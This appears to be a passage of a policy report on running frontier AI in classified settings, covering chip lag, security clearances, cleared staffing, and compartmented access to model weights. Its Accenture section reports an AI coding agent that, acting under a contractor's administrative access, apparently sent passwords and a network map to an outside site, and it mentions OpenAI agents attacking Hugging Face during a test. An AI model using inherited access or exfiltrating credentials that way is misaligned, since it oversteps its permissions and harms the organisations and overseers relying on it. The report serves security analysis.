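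A provider could have installed newer chips without saying so, especially at Top Secret, so the open-ended lags may be overstated. It is especially unclear which chips AWS has at Top Secret. Google's isolated system has no single lag, because each installation has its own hardware. The biggest unknown is quantity, since the providers do not say how many AI chips any classified region holds. Microsoft says only that H200 deployments can scale to "thousands of GPUs", while a frontier training cluster has tens or hundreds of thousands.

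The lag can shrink, as it has in GovCloud, AWS's unclassified government regions. Nvidia's A100 reached GovCloud in August 2022 (AWS (2022)), 21 months after its commercial launch. Blackwell arrived in May 2026 (AWS (2026)), 12 months after its commercial launch.

### Microsoft's isolated GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had already started working out how to run OpenAI's models away from the internet. In *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, Manson (2024) reports that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said his team wasn't sure how to do it when they started in 2022.

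The isolated GPT-4 went live on 2 May 2024, nearly 14 months after the commercial release. It ran on a network that only the US government could reach, and about 10,000 people could in theory have used it. The model was static, so it could read a user's files but did not learn from them. Microsoft did not want secrets from one conversation to appear in another.

After GPT-4 went live, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it before analysts could use it for real work. Chappell would not predict when they would finish, because the government controlled the process (DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024)). On 16 January 2025, Azure OpenAI Service and 25 other products were approved for Top Secret work under ICD 503 (Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025)). DISA authorized Azure OpenAI Service for Secret work a few weeks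 later (Microsoft (2025)).

Approved use therefore began 22 months after GPT-4's release. The model went live after about 14 months, and authorization came more than eight months later. Those eight months may include further engineering as well as government review. Customers also got a newer model than the original GPT-4, since the January announcement named GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

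Later models reached classified regions much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Microsoft made it available in Secret and Top Secret regions five weeks later, on 15 January 2026. Microsoft attributed the accelerated timeline to demand from government customers (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). It probably also helped that the agencies had already approved the service that runs the models, and that Microsoft had just installed the H200s.

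It isn't clear that a five-week lag has become normal. By September 2026 Microsoft was offering GPT-5.6 in its unclassified government regions, but its announcement did not mention the classified ones. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), an analyst's guide updated in August 2026, still lists GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the classified clouds. Newer models may have reached classified networks by other routes under the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies.

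### Causes of the lag

Approval time is the best-supported explanation for the lag. The GPT-4 service waited over eight months for approval after it was running, and Microsoft has already submitted for authorization the 30-odd products that its roadmap lists as awaiting review. Microsoft had also finished building the Azure Government Top Secret regions by December 2020 and was working on accreditation (Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US Government data classifications*), but they opened eight months later. DISA tends to authorize services in batches, so a finished product may wait for others. It authorized one batch of ten for AWS's Secret region after an evaluation that covered 859 security controls (AWS).

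Small demand is also a well-supported explanation for the lag, though the evidence is less direct. Ten thousand possible users are very few for a cloud company, and Microsoft says it moved faster on GPT-5.2 because customers asked. Its roadmap lists H200 machines for Secret regions but not for any unclassified government region, which suggests that a provider can put classified customers ahead of other government customers when it expects them to use the hardware.

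Chip supply is probably a smaller cause of the delay than it seems. AWS's M6id machines use ordinary Intel processors that were about four years old when the machines reached the Secret region in June 2025 (AWS (2025)). These processors were hardly scarce, yet they took almost three times as long to arrive as the scarce H100. AWS also supplied Blackwell Ultra chips to new commercial regions in August 2026, which suggests that it had some to spare but expected to earn more from them there than in classified regions. Scarcity may still matter for a very large order.

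There is little direct evidence on power and space, because providers do not publish the electrical capacity of their classified buildings. Microsoft says it is "actively expanding" GPU capacity in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Amazon plans to build new data centres instead of just filling existing ones. Both could reflect a shortage of suitable buildings or rising demand.

Microsoft needed 18 months to build a GPT-4 system that runs without the parent cloud, even though OpenAI was building the model anyway. Most of that work looks like a one-time effort, given how quickly GPT-5.2 followed. Updates are a more lasting problem. Oracle describes patching in its isolated regions as "infrequent", so customers may wait longer for improvements even after a service arrives.

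A shortage of cleared staff is the least documented cause of the lag. Every new chip or service needs people with clearances to install and maintain it, so a shortage would delay everything else. No provider blames a shortage in its announcements, but companies have little reason to admit one there, so the omission is weak evidence against it.

### Amazon's plan to spend $50 billion

Amazon's November 2025 plan to spend up to $50 billion on its government regions is the largest promise to close the gap. Construction was to begin in 2026, and government customers would get Nvidia chips, Amazon's own Trainium chips, and models including Anthropic's Claude (Amazon).

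If each accelerator needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the planned 1.3 gigawatts could run about 870,000 of them. An even split between Amazon's six government regions would give each region about 145,000, enough for a frontier training cluster if Amazon put them all on one site. But a region usually spreads its machines over several sites. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity between classification levels, so most of it could go to unclassified GovCloud. Amazon designed the expansion for government customers, so a private developer would need a route such as AWS Secret Cloud for Industry.

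There is little public sign of finished construction. In June 2026 Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, still said Amazon was "investing" the $50 billion (Washington Technology). The publicly known completed steps are smaller, such as Blackwell machines in GovCloud and the second Secret region, which Amazon had announced five months before the plan. Microsoft's H200s are the clearest recent improvement in chips that customers can use for classified work. CoreWeave and Leidos had only announced their SCIF data centres.

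### Why training suffers more than running

Agencies that mainly run finished models can tolerate chips that are a year behind. A model gives answers of the same quality on an H100 as on a Blackwell, though each answer may take longer and cost more. If 10,000 analysts each asked 20 questions a day and got 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in reply to each, the load would average about 2,300 tokens a second. A few dozen eight-GPU machines could probably handle that even at busy times.

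Because training uses so many chips, slower ones add a lot to its cost. AWS says its Blackwell machines perform up to twice as well as its H200 machines. At that ratio, a run that took 100,000 Blackwell chips three months would need 200,000 H200s for the same time, or 100,000 for six months. The 200,000 H200s would draw 140 megawatts before cooling, at roughly 700 watts each, compared with 100 megawatts for the Blackwells, at roughly 1,000 watts each. In a classified building, the H200s would also need twice as much accredited floor space.

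A given lag matters more when chip generations are short. Hopper chips were the newest on AWS for 22 months, from July 2023 until Blackwell arrived in May 2025. Secret-level customers got the H100 13 months into that period, so they had the newest generation for only nine months. Microsoft's classified customers did worse with the H200, which reached them after Blackwell was already on sale commercially. Blackwell Ultra followed Blackwell on AWS after six months. If new chips keep arriving that quickly, a region that runs a year behind will never have the current one.

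A developer that built its own isolated cluster could avoid part of this delay by ordering chips directly from the manufacturer instead of waiting for other customers to create demand. But if it wanted government accreditation, it would need assessors to examine each new generation of hardware before the chips arrived. An eight-month wait, like GPT-4's, would have used up more than a third of Hopper's time as the leading generation.

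## Staffing isolated compute with cleared vendor personnel

A cloud provider that is short of cleared staff cannot fix the shortage by training more people, because only the government grants clearances, and only for government work. AI developers may therefore have no way to get their staff cleared. Many of their researchers are also foreign nationals, who are not eligible for an ordinary clearance.

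### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before its staff can get their own clearances. A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it covers the company rather than a building, and the company's arrangements for storing the information need separate approval.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that needs classified access. The usual evidence of that need is DD Form 254, the part of a contract that sets out its security requirements, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. Sponsorship can begin while the company is still bidding on the contract.

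The Code of Federal Regulations applies a similar test to employees, requiring an employer to first determine that a person's access is essential to a classified contract. This limits how many people know secrets and stops companies from using government investigations as free background checks.

A developer that trains a model with its own money for its own customers has no classified contract to justify clearing its staff. If it won a small classified contract, it could get clearances for the people working on it, and the government would keep vetting them while they also worked on commercial models. But the government can end the developer's facility clearance when the need for access ends, and the employees would then lose their access.

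The government also reviews a company's foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must file a certificate of its foreign interests, the SF-328, according to *Mitigation Process*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA can accept some foreign influence if the company agrees to limit it. Under a special security agreement, for example, a foreign owner keeps some say in the business while cleared American directors control classified matters. Top Secret and SCI work can need further measures. An AI developer that has raised billions from foreign investors should expect questions about them.

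The company's senior manager, facility security officer and insider threat official must all hold clearances, and the two security officials must be US citizens. DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap* gives companies 45 days to submit their paperwork, but the company gets its clearance only after the government has decided all three cases. DCSA aims to vet 90% of company packages within 14 days and to have any limits on foreign influence in place within an average of 45 days. If the company's managers have never held clearances, their personal investigations will probably take much longer than either of these steps.

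### Clearing a person

An applicant first fills out the SF-86, a long questionnaire covering past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, criminal record and drug use. DCSA has begun to replace it with a simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Only about 300 people had completed the new form by the end of June 2026, and the government plans to use it for everyone by September 2027, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting.

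Investigators then check the answers against records, and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. DCSA does about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

An official then weighs the findings against published guidelines and decides whether the person is eligible, a step called adjudication. Debt or a foreign spouse does not automatically disqualify anyone. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which an ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance does not require. *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former intelligence official, calls the CIA's process, which includes a polygraph, "uniquely intimidating".

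The government used to reinvestigate cleared personnel every five years or so. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert security staff to changes. DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Continuous vetting should catch a new arrest or a sudden debt much sooner, but someone has to investigate each alert. Open investigations of these alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter to June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

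### Current waiting times

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from a recruitment site for cleared workers, gave contractors' waits for the last quarter of 2025 as 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. Those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs has since reported averages over all cases for April to June 2026:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
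|---|---|---|
| Initiation, when the applicant completes the forms | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Because the method changed, the increase between the two sets of figures does not show how much waits have lengthened. The totals are still far above the government's targets of 75 days for its high-risk category, which includes Top Secret, and 40 days for the category that includes Secret.

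DCSA's investigations have become much faster over the past year, so the main delay is now in adjudication. This progress may not last, because the agency's inventory of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter. The council's main report uses a narrower count, which rose from 101,000 to 121,000 between the second and third quarters. GAO found that much of the timing data published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait, so older statistics are unreliable for judging the trend.

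About 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled in continuous vetting in the same period, roughly a quarter of all enrollees. This implies a total of about 3.9 million, though some of these people have changed jobs or left sensitive positions.

Employers have two ways around the wait. First, many new staff start work after a quick check, called a preliminary determination, while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting don't have to wait for a final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Second, a company can hire someone who already has a clearance. Moving a clearance between employers within the Pentagon's system takes about two days, so a cloud company opening a region has a strong incentive to recruit from other contractors. But this doesn't increase the number of cleared engineers, and it can lead companies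 to put clearances ahead of skill.

### The people on site

An isolated region needs people with different kinds of access, and some of them never have to see any data.

| Staff | What they can reach | Could an escorted outsider do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware technicians | Servers, drives and cables | For some repairs, if staff first remove or shut down anything that holds secrets |
| Network and systems engineers | Switches, encryptors, user accounts and logs | Hardly ever, because their control is too broad to supervise |
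| Electricians and cooling engineers | Plant rooms, and sometimes the data hall | Usually |
| Guards | Doors, gates and alarms | No, though they need no access to the machines |
| Security officers | Visitor lists, clearance records and reports of violations | No |

An escort is a cleared person who accompanies and watches someone without the required clearance. When a manufacturer's engineer comes to repair a cooling pump, for example, security staff check the engineer's identity and tools, and cleared staff hide or shut down anything secret along the route. The escort then keeps the engineer in sight, stops them from touching other equipment, and checks what they take out. Each hour of the engineer's work takes an hour of the escort's time, so escorting gives a site access to outside skills without reducing the cleared labour it needs.

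The escort also has to understand the work. NIST's guidelines on maintenance, as quoted by the news organisation ProPublica, require escorts who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified". An escort with no technical training can see a visitor open the wrong cabinet, but probably wouldn't notice the visitor fitting the wrong component.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

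In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them remotely. The arrangement covered Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. It did not involve Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret regions.

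The Pentagon's cloud rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this data. Microsoft had a global workforce. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using them around 2016.

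In a typical session, an engineer in China filed a request to work on a fault. An escort in the United States accepted it and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system, so officially the engineer never accessed it.

Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. An advertisement by one staffing contractor, Insight Global, offered pay from $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills listed as "highly preferred". According to one escort, the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. That is at most about one per escort per working day, so the team probably lacked expertise more than time, although it may also have supervised engineers in other countries.

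Better pay would have solved only part of the problem, because a team of generalists could not have judged every specialist's commands. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an escort would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. He also said that only the people who work on a cloud service know enough to fix its deeper faults. Escorts could make sure that an engineer did not view passwords or customer data, which Erickson described as their main job. The system therefore gave some protection to secrecy but did much less to keep the machines working correctly.

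Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk "minimal". These safeguards are useful, but logs mostly help after the event. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was sure that a malicious change would be caught, but not that this would happen before it did damage. An AI developer could recover from some kinds of sabotage by reverting to an earlier checkpoint, but it couldn't get back a stolen copy of its weights.

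ProPublica did not establish that any escorted engineer had attacked the government. Its evidence about daily practice comes largely from one anonymous escort and several former staff, but Microsoft acknowledged that the system existed. Microsoft also said it had disclosed the system to the government, though John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, said he had not known about it. A former contractor had reported his concerns to a Pentagon hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general closed the case and referred it to management.

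Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems but, according to ProPublica, the company still defended escorted sessions as "tightly monitored". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access Pentagon systems, but in August the department told ProPublica that using them with escorts "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country of origin.

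In September the Pentagon barred technology vendors from using personnel based in China and was still investigating the escort programme, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The ban covered the country that worried officials most, but it did not solve the problem of unqualified supervision, since Microsoft's engineers in India and the European Union also maintained these systems.

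An AI cluster will need outside experts too, because no developer employs people who know every chip, switch and storage system as well as their makers do. The safest arrangement would be to send the outside expert a description of the fault with anything sensitive removed, and have a qualified employee write the fix. If the expert has to supply code, a second engineer who understands that component could test it on an isolated machine first. Both options would make repairs slower than pasting in the expert's commands.

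### The Accenture allegations

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. According to IBTimes UK's account of the story, the AI agent ran there for about two months with the contractor's administrative access. It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The system was on NIPRNet, which is unclassified and connected to the internet.

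Accenture said that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not name the investigators or say whether it denied that the connection and the transfer had happened. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of the systems. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the information or that classified data was involved. It is unclear whether Accenture had any duty to report an incident.

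If the allegations are true, the contractor gave an AI tool the access that the government had granted to a person. Microsoft's escorts passed on commands they couldn't judge, and an employee who lets an agent act under their login may do the same much faster. A complete air gap would have blocked this route, because the agent could not have reached a commercial AI service or an outside website. But AI developers run their own agents inside their clusters, so they should give each agent a separate account with narrow permissions to keep it from inheriting all of its user's access.

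### Foreign staff in AI laboratories

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). This overstates the share who could not get a clearance, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The companies do not publish their own figures. Still, a rule that admitted only cleared people to frontier training would probably exclude many of the researchers who do it now.

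Only US citizens are eligible for a normal clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to particular information, but not to Top Secret information. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and several generations of AI models come out in that time.

A laboratory generally can't decide on its own to hire only citizens. Federal immigration law generally forbids employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. Civil rights law bars discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that need a clearance under a federal security programme. Without a classified contract, a developer would have trouble using either exception, and without a government sponsor it would also have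 trouble getting its staff cleared.

State law can restrict background checks. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that commissions an outside background report must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

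Export law applies even if the laboratory holds no classified information. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An employer seeking a common work visa such as an H-1B must certify whether the job will need an export licence.

The Commerce Department used this power on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but it could impose them on another model.

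Just Security's writers propose adapting the technology control plans that defence and chip companies already use. Such a plan sets out who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions, and covers physical security, information security, screening, training and self-evaluation. Their version for AI laboratories would scale the checks to the harm that a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
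- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons knowledge, would answer questions about travel, business ties and regular contact with certain foreign governments.
- The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face scrutiny modelled on the government's own clearance guidelines, with continuous vetting.

Laboratories would also log what employees ask internal models and how the models answer, since a model can produce controlled information that nobody stored in a file. Some cases would still be difficult. For example, arms export rules set a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a laboratory might have to keep them out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model.

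This plan looks more workable than a citizens-only rule, but it was designed mainly for export compliance, and a spy could pass most of its checks. The top tier requires intelligence records that a private employer can't see.

### Whether laboratories should have government clearances

The best argument for government clearances is that the government has information that employers cannot get. It can compare an applicant's contacts with its own intelligence about foreign spies, and keep vetting them for years. Clearances would also let officials brief a laboratory's staff on specific threats. Congress appears interested. An intelligence authorization bill described by ClearanceJobs calls for an AI security playbook that covers clearance decisions, insider threats and the protection of model weights.

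The most serious objection is the loss of researchers. If foreign researchers cannot work on the best models in America, some will work on models elsewhere, and China is the main alternative according to Just Security. Eight months is a long time for a new employee to wait for a clearance in such a fast-moving field. Clearances would also give the government a lot of power over a private company, because an official could in effect remove a researcher from their job by revoking their clearance.

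Clearances also fail to stop some insiders, and authorized users have compromised JWICS. Clearances reduce the chance of hiring a spy, but they do little to stop someone who becomes disillusioned after being hired and never does anything that appears in a database.

A shortage of government investigators is a weaker objection, because a developer that submitted 3,000 people at once would add only about 2% to DCSA's inventory of 152,000 cases.

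Government vetting seems worth the delay for people who run the hardware, hold the encryption keys or can copy the weights, because there are few of them and each could cause enormous damage. For most researchers, its drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits, as long as the laboratory's systems keep them from copying the weights.

The government may be able to help without granting clearances. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, and lists help with vetting personnel as one option. An agency could check staff in a laboratory's most sensitive roles against its own records and send back only a recommendation, which would keep the intelligence secret and might ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. It could check foreign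 nationals the same way, though it would know much less about recent arrivals.

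## Compartments and need-to-know as a way to limit access to model weights

Vetting cannot predict which trusted employee will later become careless, angry or open to blackmail. Classified systems therefore also limit how much any one trusted person can access, and the best-known method is sensitive compartmented information (SCI). An AI laboratory could use the same approach to decide who may handle a model's weights, who may only ask the model questions, and who may learn how it was trained.

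### How SCI works

SCI is divided into control systems, each of which protects a type of source. The Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) covers four. Special Intelligence (SI) protects intercepted communications, and GAMMA protects the most sensitive of those intercepts. TALENT KEYHOLE (TK) protects satellite collection, and the HUMINT Control System protects human spies. A control system can contain smaller compartments, such as one for a single operation.

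A person joins and leaves a control system in six steps.

1. **Nomination.** A manager puts forward someone whose job requires the information. Nominees should expect to stay in the job for more than a year.
2. **Eligibility.** A central office reviews the background investigation and decides whether the person may hold SCI at all.
3. **Need-to-know.** A senior intelligence official approves access to the particular control system, and may not delegate that decision.
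4. **Indoctrination.** A security officer explains the rules and the person signs a nondisclosure agreement. Each compartment has its own indoctrination, according to the Department of Defense's *Mission Debrief*, a training page.
5. **Refreshers.** The person's name stays on the access list, and they attend a briefing every year.
6. **Debriefing.** When the need ends, the person signs a form acknowledging that their duty of secrecy continues, and security staff remove their access.

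Labels show which access lists apply to the data. A document marked TOP SECRET//SI/TK contains intercepts and satellite material. To read it, a person needs a Top Secret clearance, admission to both SI and TK, and a work-related reason. Computer systems can check the first two conditions automatically. The federal security control *PS-3(2) Formal Indoctrination*, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires organisations to verify that users have been admitted to every restricted type of information they can access on a system.

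Suppose an Army engineer with a Top Secret clearance wants to read a SECRET//TK satellite report on a river crossing. Her clearance is higher than the report requires, but she cannot open it because nobody has admitted her to TK. Admission to SI would not help. If an official admitted her to TK, she could read this report but would still have no right to read TK reports on a foreign navy.

The most sensitive items also need two people. Under two-person integrity, which applies to Top Secret encryption keys, nobody may be alone with the key, so a thief needs an accomplice or a colleague who isn't paying attention. The first volume of the Department of Defense manual has procedures for numbering, copying, transporting and destroying SCI documents.

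Computers enforce classification levels and compartments well, but need-to-know depends mostly on people's judgement. A network may check that a user has SI access and then let them read thousands of SI reports unrelated to their job.

### Wider sharing after 2001

The CIA learned in early 2000 that one of the future September 11 hijackers had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watch list until August 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that agencies had guarded information too closely, and urged them to move from a culture of "need to know" to one of "need to share". That year, Congress ordered agencies to build systems for sharing terrorism information. The State Department also made a large database of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet.

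Sharing probably helped analysts connect reports that had sat in separate agencies, though nobody can count the attacks it prevented. The drawback is easier to see, because many people with no use for the cables could now read them.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to SIPRNet and JWICS. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 files, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables from embassies around the world. Her work concerned Iraq, but her access on SIPRNet was not limited to files about Iraq.

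Her computer let her copy files in bulk to removable media, and nobody was watching for unusual downloads. Army investigators also faulted her supervisors for leaving her access in place after seeing signs that she was in serious distress. Afterwards the Pentagon disabled copying to removable media on most SIPRNet machines, and the State Department took its cable database off the network. In October 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a programme to detect insider threats.

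Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered systems for the NSA in Hawaii. Administrators often have broad access because they have to move files and repair the machines that hold them. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents. He had taken more than he passed on, and the House intelligence committee later put the total taken at 1.5 million.

One administrator could copy a great deal without a second person's approval, and officials later said the Hawaii site lacked monitoring software that the NSA used elsewhere. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. A laboratory should not expect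 to finish such reforms quickly, since the NSA had not done so three years after its worst leak.

Jack Teixeira was a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped maintain classified networks. He had access to SCI and JWICS, and in 2022 and 2023 he posted secret reports, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group.

The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that colleagues had seen Teixeira reading intelligence and taking notes on it. Supervisors told him to stop, but some people who knew about his behaviour deliberately did not report it fully, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. His unit had also invited technicians to intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it harder to question anyone's need-to-know. On night shifts nobody checked what staff printed. The Air Force disciplined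 15 people, and the Pentagon created an office to oversee its monitoring for insider threats.

All three had legitimate access to the networks they took material from, so an air gap alone would not have stopped them. Snowden and Teixeira had access because they maintained the machines, but their jobs did not require them to read what the machines held. The comparable people in an AI laboratory are cluster administrators, who may have no interest in the weights but control every machine that holds them.

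### Who needs the raw weights

Most of the people who work on a model need its answers, or the results of experiments on it. Very few need a copy.

| Group | What the work needs | Does a person need the raw weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who debug training or adapt a model to new chips | Particular checkpoints, for a short time | Sometimes |
| Researchers who fine-tune models | To change the weights | Rarely, if they can submit data and settings to a service that runs the job |
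| Researchers who study a model's internal workings | Measurements taken while it runs | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Cluster administrators | Control of the machines | No, but they can often reach them |
| Safety testers | Answers, sometimes with safeguards removed | Usually not |
| Product staff, data contractors and customers | Answers | No |

The software that trains and serves the model needs constant access to the weights, but the people who operate it do not need to be able to copy them. A laboratory could therefore put the raw weights in a compartment open only to a short list of named people, and give other staff access only to services that use the weights on their behalf. It could record who requested each checkpoint and why, and remove people from the list when their task ended. The official who approves access should probably be outside the research team, since a research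 manager with a deadline has a reason to approve requests.

A short access list and a two-person rule work much better together. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on the list has a 1% chance each year of becoming a thief or losing control of their account, and that anyone on the list can approve anyone else's request.

| People on the list | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
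|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

The middle column shows the risk when one person can copy the weights alone, and the last column shows the risk under a two-person rule. These figures assume that compromises are independent and that honest approvers refuse improper requests. However, a hostile state might recruit two colleagues or hack two accounts at once, and an approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request adds no protection.

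### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic's May 2025 report on the protections for ASL-3, the security level it introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes a two-party rule for access to model weights. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, security systems can block the unusual traffic that copying a large amount of data would create. The company called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

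Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes further controls. Privileged users must log in again every hour. Only approved devices can connect to systems holding weights, and those systems refuse requests from unapproved network locations even if the password is valid. In August the company said it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to such systems and configured its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

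OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, along with limits on the rate of access to model parameters. Models run in restricted environments with outbound traffic limited by default.

OpenAI has also reportedly adopted something close to compartments. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it develops projects under "tenting", in which only people read into a project can see its code and data or discuss it. The company used tents for its o1 model. The evidence for tenting comes from the press, as the framework does not mention it. In August 2026, after its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said it was further controlling access to weights.

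These measures resemble SCI's access lists and two-person rules, but Anthropic does not yet claim that they would stop the kind of person who caused the three leaks. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 is meant to stop, and defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so it would cover a junior technician like Teixeira if he maintained those systems. Two-party approval would still make theft harder for such a person.

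Outsiders have also questioned whether the company meets the standard it does claim, and the essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that it does not. Part of the disagreement is about employees of partner companies, who can physically access the machines but are not authorised to use the weights. Neither side can settle this from public documents.

Monitoring is incomplete as well. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that its after-the-fact review of internal AI use still missed some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI agents. This would address the failure that the Manning and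 Snowden cases share, but the Teixeira case shows that an organisation can see warning signs and fail to act.

Full isolation is further off. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though they lacked matching physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

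### Splitting a secret

An intelligence agency can divide knowledge of a secret operation so that one officer knows the agent's name, another knows the meeting place, and a third reads only the resulting reports. Each piece is useful to its holder, and someone who steals one piece learns little about the rest.

Model weights are hard to divide into compartments because a model needs nearly all of them to work. Giving ten engineers a tenth each would leave none of them with a usable model. A thief who collected nine of the ten parts might be able to retrain the missing one for much less than the cost of a new model, so withholding one part may protect the model less than it seems to.

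Splitting the key that encrypts the weights is easier. Suppose the key is the four-digit number 7342. A computer picks a random number, say 9105, for the first custodian and gives the second 8237. The two numbers add up to 17342, and dropping the leading 1 gives the key. Each number alone is random, so neither custodian can learn anything about the key from their own number. Real keys are far longer, but the same arithmetic works.

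This protects stored checkpoints well. It protects weights less during training, when they are normally unencrypted in the memory of thousands of accelerators and an administrator who controls those machines may not need the key to read them. The SL5 Standard's Weight Enclave and its custodians are meant to protect the weights both in storage and in use.

### Asking is not copying

Anyone who reads a secret report learns its contents, and a later debriefing can only remind them of their legal duty to keep the secret. People can use a model, however, without having access to its weights. An employee who asked a model 200 questions a day and received 1,000 tokens in reply to each would collect less than a megabyte of text a day. At that rate, it would take about 17,000 years to collect as much data as a 5-terabyte checkpoint holds, and the employee would still not have the weights.

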